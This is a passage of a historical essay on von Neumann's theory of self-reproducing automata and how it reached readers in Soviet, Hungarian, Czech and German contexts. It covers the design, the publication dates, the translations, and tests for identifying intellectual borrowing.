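# How von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and his singularity remark were received outside the English-speaking world

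## What von Neumann wrote and said, and how a debt to him can be recognised

John von Neumann (Budapest, 28 December 1903 – Washington, 8 February 1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician. In the last ten years of his life he worked out how a self-reproducing automaton could function. This is a machine, real or mathematical, that builds a working copy of itself, including the instructions for building further copies. He also compared computers with the brain in a short book left unfinished at his death, and in 1958 his friend Stanisław Ulam reported a conversation with him about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. These ideas reached readers in the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Germany and elsewhere. Writers in those countries also wrote about machines that reproduce or escape human control, and some of them may not have drawn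 on his work. Identifying those who did requires knowing what he wrote and when others could read it.

Von Neumann took a doctorate in mathematics in Budapest and a degree in chemistry in Zurich, taught in Berlin and Hamburg, and moved to Princeton in 1930. Arthur Burks, who helped design the early computer ENIAC and later edited von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), traces von Neumann's interest in automata to wartime computing. Von Neumann needed fast machines for problems in fluid dynamics. He then drew up the first logical design of an electronic computer that could store and alter its own program, and went on to look for a theory that would cover both computers and nervous systems.

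Ulam was the witness to the singularity remark, and he also suggested that von Neumann set his self-reproducing machine in a grid of cells. He came from Lwów, then in Poland. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, he recalled being in a group of students in Lwów in 1927 when von Neumann, already famous for his work on set theory, came to a congress there. Ulam first travelled to the United States in 1935 at von Neumann's invitation, and the two remained friends.

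Much of the foreign discussion took place under the heading of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system compares its output with a goal and uses the difference to correct itself. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, judged von Neumann's theory of automata very close to Wiener's cybernetics and thought that each had influenced the other. Von Neumann relied more on logic and digital computers, while Wiener relied more on physiology and control engineering. This overlap makes debts to von Neumann hard to trace, because a cyberneticist could pick up the idea of a self-reproducing machine from general discussion in the field without reading him.

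### The English originals and their dates

The earliest published account of self-reproducing automata was von Neumann's lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which he read on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting in Pasadena on the brain and behaviour. Most of it concerns computers and nerve cells. Near the end he sketched an automaton that builds another from a coded description and then copies the description into it, and he conjectured a complexity threshold below which machines can make only simpler machines. The reference list of *Von Neumann's contributions to automata theory* gives the symposium volume's publishers as Wiley in New York and Chapman & Hall in London, and its date as 1951. The London imprint may have made it a little easier to find in Europe. In a footnote von Neumann called the text an outline and promised a detailed account "on another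 occasion", but he never published one.

He gave a fuller version in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, but outsiders could not read them until 1966. The lectures were taped to help him write a book. The recording came out badly and has since disappeared, and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages, especially where von Neumann had used the blackboard. Burks rebuilt the text using two sets of notes from the audience and warned that much of it was "heavily edited". The sentences historians now quote as von Neumann's words of 1949 are therefore partly Burks's.

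The other half of the 1966 book is a manuscript that von Neumann began in the autumn of 1952 and dropped about a year later. In it he moved the problem into a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that each change state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. The draft breaks off when the machine's tape unit is not quite finished, and it contains errors, a few of which required redesign. Burks corrected the errors and wrote a closing chapter showing how the construction could be completed.

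Von Neumann's work on faulty components was published sooner. He gave five lectures on it in January 1952, which appeared in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies* as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He asked how a large machine, or a brain, can work dependably when each part sometimes fails. One of his answers was to replace every wire with a bundle of wires and treat the signal as "on" when nearly all of them are on and "off" when very few are. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked through the figures in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958). If a component errs once in 200 operations, multiplying the number of parts by 60,000 reduces the chance of error to 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, a machine as large and fast as the brain could run for a century with about one mistake.

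Von Neumann wrote *The Computer and the Brain* as lectures, but never delivered them. Early in 1955, Yale University invited him to give its Silliman Lectures the following spring, but in August doctors found that he had bone cancer. In the preface reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, his widow Klara describes how he went on writing at night, then from a wheelchair, and took the unfinished manuscript with him into hospital. Yale published it in May 1958, the same month as the memorial issue of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* with the articles by Ulam and Shannon.

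*Man Viewed as a Machine* (1955), John Kemeny's article in *Scientific American*, belongs with these originals because it introduced the self-reproducing machine to a wide public during von Neumann's lifetime. It is based on the four Vanuxem Lectures von Neumann gave at Princeton in March 1953, and also draws on the first two chapters of his manuscript. Von Neumann had already promised the manuscript to the University of Illinois Press and did not want to write up the lectures himself, so Kemeny, a mathematician, did it for him.

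| Work | Given or written | In print |
|---|---|---|
| Hixon lecture | 20 September 1948 | 1951 |
| Illinois lectures | December 1949 | 1966 |
| Lectures on reliable organisms | 4–15 January 1952 | 1956 |
| Manuscript on the cellular automaton | autumn 1952 to 1953 | 1966 |
| Vanuxem Lectures, as retold by Kemeny | 2–5 March 1953 | April 1955 |
| *The Computer and the Brain* | 1955–56, never delivered | May 1958 |
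| Ulam's memoir | reached the journal 8 February 1958 | May 1958 |

For a reader in Moscow or Warsaw, the right-hand column matters most. Until 1951 such a reader had no printed account of the self-reproducing automaton. The Hixon text, printed that year, gave the logical plan but not the grid. Kemeny's article brought the cellular version to the public in 1955. In 1958 Shannon added a short technical description of square cells with 29 possible states each, and a rule that determines a cell's next state from its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. The worked-out design did not appear in print until 1966. Anything a foreign author wrote about it before then rests on the Hixon lecture, these summaries, or private contact.

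Von Neumann did share his ideas privately. He described the parts of his machine in three talks to a small group of friends at Princeton in June 1948, and in October 1952 he sent the first chapter of the manuscript to his colleague Herman Goldstine. Ulam briefly mentioned a cellular framework in a paper he presented in 1950. Shannon wrote that some of the work survived only in colleagues' memories of casual conversations. But the people Burks thanks for such memories were von Neumann's associates in America, and anyone claiming that the ideas reached Europe this way needs to name the person who carried them.

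### Three kinds of origin and three tests

An idea about self-reproducing or runaway machines can be related to von Neumann in one of three ways. It descends directly from him if its author took it from his own text or a translation of it. It descends indirectly if its author took it from a popular article, lecture or book that drew on von Neumann, such as Kemeny's. It is independent if its author reached something similar without using von Neumann's work as a source. Von Neumann left no text of the singularity remark, so anyone who repeats it, even from Ulam's own page, is at best drawing on him indirectly.

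Authors seldom record where an idea came from, so historians have to infer it. It helps to check whether an author had access to von Neumann's work, acknowledged it, and repeated content distinctive to it.

The test of access is whether the author could have read or heard the idea by the date in question. It is most useful for ruling out a debt. For example, no Soviet article of 1960 can draw on the printed Illinois lectures. A positive answer proves much less, since the author may never have opened a book that was available, and the date of printing in New York is only the earliest possible date for a reader abroad.

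Having worked with von Neumann is weak evidence of a debt to him. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, recounts in detail the career of Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist who joined von Neumann's group at Princeton in January 1953. He used the group's computer to run experiments in which numbers copied themselves along a row of squares. But he had tried such experiments by hand on graph paper before he arrived, and he took his guiding idea from Russian botanists who held that the genes of a cell descend from once independent organisms. Barricelli's rules allowed his numbers to reproduce from the start, whereas von Neumann wanted to build reproduction out of parts that lacked it. On this evidence, Barricelli did not get his central idea from von Neumann.

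Acknowledgement means that the author names von Neumann. Its absence proves little, because writers for magazines and newspapers often leave out their sources, as do scholars in a hurry. Von Neumann himself told Goldstine that his 1952 chapter still had no references and no account of the "origin of the ideas", only places marked for footnotes, and Burks had to supply the credit to Ulam for the cells. Naming von Neumann does not show that the debt is direct, since an author may cite the Hixon volume after reading only a magazine's account of it. It is therefore worth checking whether the details in the author's text occur in the work cited.

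The last test is whether the idea has distinctive content, meaning features found in von Neumann but not in older stories of machines that breed. In those stories machines have offspring, or build their successors as workers build anything else. Von Neumann's automaton uses one coded description in two ways, first following it as instructions and then copying it without interpreting it, and chance changes to the description pass to later generations. Separating these two uses was far from obvious in the 1940s. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, pointed out that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger got it wrong in 1944, when he took chromosomes to be "architect's plan and builder's craft in one".

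Still, an author could have reached the same design without von Neumann, from at least two other sources. One was the work of the English logician Alan Turing, who had described a computing machine able to imitate any other from a coded description. Von Neumann said that his principle was closely related to one in Turing's work, and a logician abroad who knew Turing's paper already had half of the solution. The other source was biology, since living cells also copy their genetic material and use it to direct construction. As geneticists filled in the details during the 1950s and 1960s, an author could take the scheme from a biology textbook. The double use of the description is therefore stronger evidence of a debt to von Neumann in a text from 1953 than in one from 1970.

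Sharing an arbitrary detail with von Neumann is better evidence of a debt to him than sharing a good idea. Two inventors may reason their way to the same plan, but nothing obliges them both to choose 29 states per cell or to float the parts in a reservoir. A shared mistake is even better evidence. Michael Godfrey, who re-edited the lectures on unreliable components in 2010, found that errors had entered several drawings by the 1956 printing, including an incorrect threshold in one circuit. A foreign textbook with the same wrong circuit would almost certainly have taken it from that printing or from a later work derived from it. The absence of such traces means little, though, because popularisers leave these details out, and an idea that has passed through two magazines may be reduced to "a machine that copies itself".

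To illustrate the tests, suppose a Bulgarian engineer publishes a story in a Sofia magazine in 1957. In the story, a factory on the floor of the Black Sea builds a second factory from a coded tape, then copies the tape and installs the copy in the second factory. The engineer says the whole plant consists of some 200,000 cells, but names no source.

By 1957 the Hixon lecture had been in print for six years and Kemeny's article for two, so access was possible. The lack of cited sources matters little in a magazine story. The double use of the tape suggests a debt to von Neumann, and the best guess from the story's number is that the debt came indirectly, through Kemeny. *From Idea to Reality* gives Kemeny's article as the source for an estimate of about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape, while the Hixon lecture has no cells. The next step would be to find out whether any library in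 Sofia took *Scientific American*. No account of the design was in print in 1950, so if the story dated from that year and lacked the figure, independent invention would be the most likely explanation, unless the engineer had a correspondent in Princeton.

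## The self-reproducing automaton and the complexity threshold

In his 1948 Hixon lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann came to self-reproduction through a puzzle about complexity. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to interpret the description and carry it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and a line of machines should become simpler with each generation. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann wanted to know whether machines could do the same.

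Turing's theory of computing machines did not settle the question because, as von Neumann told his Illinois audience, the output of such a machine is marks on something like punched tape. He needed a machine that produced other machines, so he had to specify what machines consist of. He imagined the constructing machine floating in a reservoir with large numbers of standard parts, of about a dozen kinds. The parts could not be too capable, or they would already do what the theory was supposed to explain. If they were as small as atoms, he would get stuck in physics and chemistry. He had no rigorous rule for choosing them and relied on common sense.

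### How A, B and C reproduce themselves

The design has three components. A, the universal constructor, builds any machine made from the standard parts when given a coded description of it. B copies descriptions without interpreting them, like the office equipment of the time that read one punched tape and punched a duplicate. C, the controller, runs A, then B, then inserts the copied description into the new machine and separates that machine from its parent.

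Let φ(X) denote the description of a machine X. If X is a lathe, A+B+C with φ(lathe) inserted makes a lathe and attaches a second copy of φ(lathe) to it. Nothing has reproduced, because a lathe cannot use the description. But A can build any machine in its class, including A+B+C, so X can be A+B+C.

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A+B+C with φ(A+B+C) |
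| 1 | C runs A, which follows the description | The parent with its description, and a new A+B+C without one |
| 2 | C runs B, which copies the description | The same two machines and a loose φ(A+B+C) |
| 3 | C inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it | Two machines, each A+B+C with φ(A+B+C) |

The new machine is now in the state its parent started in, so it can repeat the process. An engineer can design A, B and C to handle any X before choosing X, then write out the description of the completed design and insert it. This order resolves the apparent circularity in the argument, in which the description and the finished machine each seem to require the other.

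If the machine used the description only as instructions, the new A+B+C would have no description and the line would end after one generation. Making the description include a description of itself would not solve this, because the longer description would then have to describe the addition, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality* credits the double use of the tape with avoiding this regress.

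In the manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann showed by counting why a machine cannot hold such a description inside its own body. In his cellular model, a machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β cells has at most αβ cells. Its description lists one number for each cell and six more for its position and size, separated by commas and closed by a period. Even if each number takes only one cell, the description needs (αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12 cells, more than twice as many as the machine. He therefore put the description on a tape outside the machine's body and left the tape out of the description. B can be small and of fixed size, because a copier that works cell by cell can handle a tape of any length.

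He also considered a machine that needed no ready-made description. It would search an object, list the parts and their connections, and build a copy from the list. If it could be applied to itself, it would come close to self-reproduction. In 1949 his objection was practical. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, and the inspecting device would have trouble keeping track of those it had already listed. By 1952 he had a deeper objection, that the copier must send signals into a working machine to inspect it, and these may change the machine during the inspection, whereas a tape stays the same when it is read. He thought it "very likely" that direct copying would fail in general, because it would lead to the paradoxes that arise in logic when a statement refers to itself, but he gave no proof.

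The Illinois lectures reverse the order of work. B first uses up the original description to make two copies, A uses up one of these in building the new machine, and C attaches the other. In his edition of von Neumann, Burks pointed out that this leaves the parent without a description, and that B would have to make three copies for both machines to be able to reproduce. The order makes no difference to the principle, but it can help identify which version a later account drew on. The version in which A works first has been in print since 1951, and the one in which B works first and A uses up a copy appeared in 1966.

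Von Neumann's automaton A builds whatever its description specifies, and his account of extra work and mutation depends on this. Retellings tend to omit this generality. In an interview published by Web of Stories, for example, Sydney Brenner says that A "will make another automaton A when furnished with a description of itself".

### Extra work and inherited changes

D can be any additional machine, such as a pump. If A+B+C starts with φ(A+B+C+D), it builds A+B+C+D and attaches a copy of φ(A+B+C+D). Every later generation will reproduce and also have a pump. Von Neumann compared this with a gene, which reproduces and also brings about the production of an enzyme. He added that the comparison is imperfect because a natural gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues" and not a full description of what it helps to produce.

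The effect of a random change depends on where it occurs. If it damages A, B or C in the machine's body, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If it alters the part of the description that specifies A, B or C, the machine can still build one offspring, but that offspring is likely to be sterile. If it alters only the part that specifies D, the offspring reproduces normally and has a different pump, D′, which its own descendants inherit. A change to the parent's actual pump would disappear in the next generation, because the parent builds from the description, not its own body. Von Neumann noted that most random changes would be lethal, and he saw the same pattern in nature.

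Von Neumann did not show that such changes would add up to evolution. In 1952 he listed the main questions of his theory, and the last was whether machines could progress from simple to complicated types and from less to more efficient ones. He left it open, partly because he had no definition of efficiency. He remarked that a designer could equip an automaton to alter its own description in response to outside stimuli, so that its offspring would inherit the effects of its experience. He also thought that conflicts between automata might produce natural selection. Both suggestions take up less than a page, and he said they needed much more analysis.

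### Floating parts and a grid of cells

Burks named the first version of the design the kinematic model, because its parts move. In the talks at Princeton in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of part. Four of them produced, passed on or combined signals. The others were a girder, a "muscle" that contracted when stimulated, a device for welding parts together and one for cutting them apart. The machine would identify a floating part by touching it with two contacts and testing how it responded to a signal. Some parts would let the signal through, a girder would not, and a muscle would contract. The description was a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder sticking out at a joint represented 1 and a joint without one represented 0.

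This version is easy to picture, but von Neumann never gave exact rules for it, and he put off the question of fuel. Shannon thought the movement of parts in real space would make the version "tremendously difficult" to work out in detail. Burks doubted the effort would be worthwhile, because the floating parts are too unlike real molecules for anyone to learn about chemistry from them, and their movement contributes nothing to the logic of control.

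The cellular model has no moving parts. It is an unlimited grid of square cells, each of which is always in one of 29 states. One state is blank. Twenty states serve as working components. Four of these are for a junction, and the other sixteen are for two kinds of wire, each of which can point in four directions and either carry a pulse or be at rest. The remaining eight are temporary states that a blank cell passes through while pulses turn it into a component. Pulses in one kind of wire can also turn wires of the other kind back into blank cells, so the machine can dismantle as well as build.

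To reproduce, the machine extends an arm two cells wide across the blank grid to an empty site. It sends pulses along the arm to put the cells near the tip into the states specified on the tape, working backwards through the site two rows at a time. When the new machine is complete, the arm delivers a starting pulse and withdraws. Until then, every cell of the new machine must be inactive, because a half-built machine that started running could disrupt its own construction. The universal constructor is therefore universal only for machines whose cells can all start inactive. Burks gives examples of small patterns of active cells that no machine in the grid can build.

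Burks also observed that the two models treat motion in opposite ways. In the kinematic model, a machine reproduces through organised motion, whereas in the cellular model it can "move" only by copying itself elsewhere and erasing the original.

Once Burks had completed its design, the cellular model proved that a self-reproducing automaton can exist under exact rules, while the kinematic model remained a plan. The proof concerns mathematical cells and leaves out energy, wear and repair. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first computer implementation of the design, in somewhat simplified form, to 1995, decades after Burks completed it.

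### The threshold as a conjecture

Von Neumann answered the puzzle about complexity by saying that both observations were right, but for machines of different sizes. In the Illinois lectures he described a "critical size" below which every machine that builds another builds a simpler one. Above this size, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others of greater ability. He guessed that this size would be "in the millions" of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds, but said he had no good estimate.

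The upper half of this claim has much better support than the lower half. Von Neumann's design shows that some machines can reproduce without loss of complexity, so the threshold is no higher than the size of that design. It does not show that all machines below a certain size must fail to do so. For that he had only everyday experience, such as the fact that a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes. He wrote in 1952 that he could not prove his constructions to be the best possible or his assumptions the fewest possible. In the Hixon lecture, he said that complexity at its lower levels is "probably" degenerative, meaning that it declines from parent to product.

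In his 1958 summary, Shannon credited von Neumann with pointing out "the existence of a critical size", below which automata can make only smaller ones, but he left out the "probably". Readers who knew the idea only from Shannon would have taken it for an established result.

Von Neumann also did not define "complication", the quantity that was supposed to have a threshold. He used the word for how difficult and involved a machine's operations are, not how intricate the machine looks, and he counted parts as a rough substitute. He called the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect", and hoped a proper definition would come from studying examples, as the concepts of energy and entropy had come from studying simple physical systems.

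But the count depends on the choice of parts. Von Neumann's guess of millions referred to simple floating parts. Kemeny's figure of about 200,000 for the later design refers to cells, each of which can do the work of several such parts, so the two numbers do not estimate the same threshold. With suitable rules, the minimum can fall to a single part. Burks describes a grid of cells with two states, 0 and 1, where a cell changes to 1 whenever one of its neighbours is 1. A lone 1 then "reproduces" in every direction. To exclude such cases, Burks required a self-reproducing automaton to be a general-purpose computer as well. This requirement makes the result about self-reproduction substantial, but it does not prove that the threshold exists.

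### A crystal, a factory and a program that prints itself

A growing crystal resembles Burks's spreading cell because each new layer has the same structure as the one below. Von Neumann accepted that a naive definition would count crystals as self-reproducing, and he proposed to exclude them by also requiring that a self-reproducing system be capable of inheritable mutation. This may not be strict enough, since a crystal would pass if a flaw in one layer caused the same flaw in the next. A firmer reason for excluding crystals is that they have no description separate from their bodies, and so can build only more crystal. Crystals also figured in the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's treatment of the subject.

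A factory that makes some of its own tools is harder to classify. Suppose it makes most of the parts for its lathes, but buys the motors and employs fitters to read the drawings and assemble the machines. It does not reproduce itself, because the fitters do the work of A and C, and somebody must also copy the drawings for the next factory. Buying the motors does not disqualify it, since von Neumann's automaton also takes its parts from the reservoir. An automatic factory that built a second factory and supplied it with a copy of the plans would reproduce itself, even if it bought its screws. If it bought its control computers, the answer would depend on how much a "part" is allowed to do, which von Neumann left to common sense.

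A program that prints itself contains the logic of the design without the construction. The following instruction works in the same way:

Print this phrase and then print it again in quotation marks: "Print this phrase and then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole line. The first printing of the phrase produces the working instruction, and the second produces the quoted description for the next reader. In his edition of von Neumann, Burks cites a Turing machine designed by C. Y. Lee that prints its own code. But the output is text, and it does nothing until another reader or computer carries it out. Such a program is not a self-reproducing automaton unless one treats the computer as part of its natural surroundings, like the reservoir. A programmer could also devise one from Turing's work alone, so describing a self-printing program does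 not show that an author drew on von Neumann.

### What can identify a borrowing

Four features of von Neumann's design can help show whether a foreign text drew on it: a description separate from the machine, the use of that description both as instructions and as something to copy, a complexity threshold, and mutation through changes to the description. The separate description is the weakest evidence, since looms worked from punched cards long before computers existed. The double use and mutation are better evidence, though weaker in later texts, which could have taken them from genetics. Mutation is stronger evidence if the text repeats von Neumann's particular case, in which a change is harmless because it affects only a by-product that the machine builds alongside its copy.

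The threshold is the most distinctive of the four because neither Turing's theory nor genetics requires a level of complexity below which machines can make only simpler machines. An author could still arrive at it independently by comparing factories with animals, as von Neumann did. A text that combines the threshold with the double use of the description is much harder to explain without his influence.

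The letters an author uses for the parts of von Neumann's automaton can show which edition the author read. In the Hixon lecture, D stands for the whole of A+B+C, and the additional machine is F. In the Illinois lectures, the additional machine is D. An author who follows the Illinois lettering has probably used the 1966 book or something based on it.

Neither the Hixon lecture nor the 1966 book forecasts that self-reproducing machines will escape human control, though some of the wording might suggest it out of context. In the Hixon lecture, C "turns loose" the new automaton only in the sense of separating it from its parent. The "explosive" process in the Illinois lectures is a growth in the complexity of what machines can build. The 1952 manuscript does describe machines that make copies without stopping, and von Neumann warned of "unforeseeable malfunctions" if they spread into an area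 that other active automata occupy. His concern was collisions on the grid, and he proposed arithmetical rules to keep the copies of a single machine apart. He also assumed unlimited parts or blank space and ignored fuel, so his models give no estimate of how fast real machines would multiply. A writer could have taken the mechanism of reproduction from these texts, but not the prediction that machines would overrun their builders.

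## When his writings could be read in other languages

Readers in Budapest or Prague who knew no English had to wait for a translation of von Neumann or an account of his work in a language they could read. Soviet publishers translated his work on self-reproduction, beginning with the Hixon lecture in 1960. Publishers in Munich and Budapest chose *The Computer and the Brain*. That book compares computers with the nervous system but does not describe a self-reproducing automaton, so its German and Hungarian readers could still know nothing of his theory of reproduction.

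### Translations with confirmed dates

Most of these dates come from *A Complete Bibliography of Publications of John von Neumann* (Beebe, 2025). Library records and forewords supply or confirm the others.

| Text | Language | Year | Publisher | Translator or editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automata Studies* | Russian | 1956 | Foreign Literature Publishing House, Moscow | Shannon and John McCarthy (editors) |
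| Hixon lecture | Russian | 1960 | State Publishing House for Physical and Mathematical Literature, Moscow | Yu. A. Danilov (translator), S. A. Yanovskaya (editor) |
| *The Computer and the Brain* | German | 1960 | Oldenbourg, Munich | Charlotte and Heinz Gumin (translators) |
| *The Computer and the Brain* | Hungarian | 1964 | Gondolat, Budapest | – |
| *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* | Russian | 1971 | Mir, Moscow | V. L. Stefanyuk (translator), V. I. Varshavsky (editor) |
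| Hixon lecture | French | 1996 | Champ Vallon, Seyssel | Jean-Paul Auffrand (translator) |
| Hixon lecture | Hungarian | 2003 at the latest | Typotex, Budapest | László Ropolyi (editor) |

*Avtomaty*, the Russian version of *Automata Studies*, came out in 1956, the same year as the original. It included *Logicheskoe ischislenie idei, otnosyashchikhsya k nervnoi aktivnosti* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1956), a translation of the 1943 paper on networks of idealised nerve cells. A reprint of that translation gives the publication details of *Avtomaty*. The volume should also contain von Neumann's lectures on unreliable components, but these do not show that Russian readers knew about the self-reproducing automaton in 1956.

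The Hixon lecture appeared in Russian in 1960, in a 112-page book called *Mozhet li mashina myslit'?* ("Can a Machine Think?"). The book takes its title from its main text, Turing's essay on machine intelligence, and includes von Neumann's lecture as a supplement. A publisher in Izhevsk reissued both texts in 1999. Beebe lists the 1960 book a second time under a German title, *Kann eine Maschine denken?*. This entry could be mistaken for a German edition of the lecture, but it gives the Russian book's city, year and number of pages.

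The Mir edition of 1971 gave Russian readers the full cellular construction. Beebe lists no translation of the 1966 book into any other language. A Slovak library catalogues the Mir edition as Von Neumann and Stefanjuk (1971), *Teorija samovosproizvodjaščichsja avtomatov*, which makes the translator look like a co-author. The entry gives no purchase date, but Russian was an obvious way for Czechs and Slovaks to read a book they could not get in their own languages.

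The Gumins' German translation of *The Computer and the Brain*, *Die Rechenmaschine und das Gehirn*, reached its sixth edition in 1991. The Hungarian translation, *A számológép és az agy*, had a second edition in 1972, and another Budapest publisher republished it in 2006. The Szeged university library's record of Székely's review, *Neumann János*, confirms the first Hungarian edition's publisher and year, but lists 131 pages where Beebe lists 130.

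The Hixon lecture was available in Hungarian by 2003, a date inferred from the contents of a later edition. The lecture is in Neumann (2023), *Neumann János válogatott írásai*, the enlarged edition of a selection that Ropolyi first published in 2003. Ropolyi explains in his foreword that he kept everything from 2003 and added some letters, part of von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC computer, part of his book on game theory, and a statement to a US Senate committee. The Hixon lecture is not among these additions, so it was already in the 2003 edition.

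The Hixon lecture may have been available in Hungarian much earlier. Ropolyi took several essays from a 1965 collection, *Válogatott előadások és tanulmányok* ("Selected Lectures and Studies"), which Mrs Ernő Lukács edited with the help of Mária Augusztinovics and András Bródy. He describes its contents as late scientific essays and early papers on game theory, but doesn't say whether the Hixon lecture is among them. If the collection's table of contents lists the lecture, the Hungarian date moves back by 38 years.

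Beebe lists no Polish, Czech, Slovak, Italian, Japanese or Chinese edition of *The Computer and the Brain*, the Hixon lecture or the 1966 book, and in French he lists only the lecture. There are reports of a Russian translation of *The Computer and the Brain* in the series *Kiberneticheskii sbornik* ("Cybernetics Collection") and of a Polish one called *Maszyna matematyczna i mózg ludzki* ("The Mathematical Machine and the Human Brain"). Beebe lists neither, and the table omits them.

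If a translation is missing from Beebe's bibliography, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Beebe omits the Hungarian collection of 1965, and one of his entries dates the Hixon lecture to 1941, seven years before von Neumann gave it. A translation in a magazine or an anthology would be even easier to miss. If an Italian or Japanese author of the 1960s quotes von Neumann at length, the national library's catalogue is a better guide than Beebe to whether the author could have read him in translation.

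The Hixon lecture appeared in Russian in 1960, nine years after it was first printed. Von Neumann's 1932 German book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics did not appear in Russian until 1964, though it had come out in French in 1947 and in Spanish in 1949. The two delays are not strictly comparable, because Soviet physicists who read German had less need of a translation. Still, by 1960 Soviet publishers evidently expected a lecture on automata to find readers.

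### What the prefaces told readers

Yanovskaya's foreword to the 1960 volume introduced a book about whether machines can think. In *Automaty a mozek* ("Automata and the Brain"), a Czech article for a journal of mathematics, physics and astronomy, Kopřiva (1962) cites her argument that a machine may imitate some kinds of mental work by following an algorithm, but that this does not prove human thought to be algorithmic. The argument is much more relevant to Turing's essay than to von Neumann's machine. A Russian who bought the book for its title would have met self-reproduction as an appendix to the discussion of whether machines can think.

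In the 1996 French volume, the Hixon lecture also follows an essay by Gérard Chazal, *La pensée et les machines* ("Thought and Machines"), whose subtitle refers to von Neumann's "algorithmic mechanism".

Burks's introduction to von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) was more directly about automata. Zdeněk Wünsch described it to Czech readers in a 1968 review of the book for the journal *Kybernetika*. In 25 pages, Burks sketches von Neumann's career and selects his ideas about computers and automata. Wünsch found the introduction and the Illinois lectures attractive because they showed how von Neumann thought, more than a set of finished results.

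He was less impressed by the construction in the second half. By 1968 he considered it mainly of historical value because others had found simpler designs, including one by the British computer scientist Edgar Codd that he called "very elegant". He still thought von Neumann's statement of the aims, and of the reasons for the demands he made on the grid, was useful. Czech readers thus learned of the full design and were told it was out of date at the same time.

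Ropolyi wrote his 2023 foreword for a public that already knew von Neumann as a national figure. To show the extent of von Neumann's influence, he reports that the English Wikipedia connects von Neumann with more than 120 special fields and questions, from artificial life to the technological singularity. Ropolyi's new comments on the Hixon lecture concern vocabulary. While preparing the EDVAC report for the volume, the editors tried to translate "computer", "computing machine" and "device" consistently, then revised the older translations to match.

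The 2023 Hungarian edition of *The Computer and the Brain* is titled *A számítógép és az agy*. The new title replaces *számológép*, a calculating machine, with *számítógép*, the modern word for a computer. A Hungarian author who quotes the text under the new title has probably used the 2023 edition, while *számológép* suggests an earlier one.

### Routes that ran ahead of translation

The simplest way to read von Neumann was in English. The Hixon lecture appeared in the original volume of 1951, and the fifth volume of his *Collected Works* reprinted it in 1963. Wünsch's review shows that specialists in Prague knew the lecture. He wrote that the Illinois lectures contain early versions of ideas "we know" in more definite form from the Hixon Symposium, and he did not explain what the symposium was.

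Wünsch also wrote that before 1966, von Neumann's unpublished work circulated among a few people as mimeographed fragments and notes from his lectures. Mimeographs were cheap copies made with stencils. According to Wünsch, these papers inspired a series of studies of construction and self-reproduction, and authors often cited them although most readers could not obtain them.

His account is good evidence that the copies existed, since he knew the field and wrote only two years after the book came out. It does not show that a copy reached Prague, because he names none of the people who had one. It also makes citations from before 1966 harder to interpret, since a foreign author who cited von Neumann's manuscript in 1964 may have had a mimeographed copy or may have taken the reference from an American who did.

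Far more people could have learned of the theory from *Scientific American*, starting with Kemeny's 1955 article. Freitas and Merkle (2004) write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that until then only a few specialists who had heard the lectures knew of it. That overlooks the printed Hixon lecture, but an engineer was unlikely to look for self-reproducing machines in a symposium on the brain, while Kemeny's article introduced them to readers who weren't looking for the subject.

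In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed, in the same magazine, an "artificial living plant" that would copy itself from natural materials instead of ready-made parts. He thought nobody would build von Neumann's floating machine, because it would serve no purpose except as a demonstration. The first model of Moore's plant would stand on the seashore and run on sunlight. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, sodium and chlorine from the water, and silicon from the beach. It would make these into wires, gears, pipes and tanks, then assemble them into another plant. People could harvest the plants for a material they contained, such as magnesium, much as they harvest cotton.

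The appeal of living plants was that their number would grow exponentially, whereas a factory turns out goods at a constant rate. If each plant took a year to produce another, one plant would become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, in 30 years. Moore warned that the plants "would soon fill up the oceans and the continents" if nobody stopped them. He proposed giving them a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them.

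Moore's article combines von Neumann's mechanism with machines that mine their own materials, a doubling time and crowded oceans, none of which appear in the Hixon lecture. If a foreign text of the late 1950s combines these details with a self-reproducing machine, they probably come from Moore, directly or through a retelling, even if the text names only von Neumann.

*Scientific American* also published an article by Ulam in June 1958 about von Neumann's views on computers and the brain, a month after Yale published his book on the subject. In 1959 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described in the magazine simple mechanical pieces that could link up into copies of an existing arrangement. These pieces do not read a description and cannot build other kinds of machine, so an author who knew self-reproduction only from Penrose would have had a working example of copying but no example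 of a universal constructor.

None of this establishes that the magazine was on the shelves in Warsaw or Sofia.

### How the theory reached Czech readers

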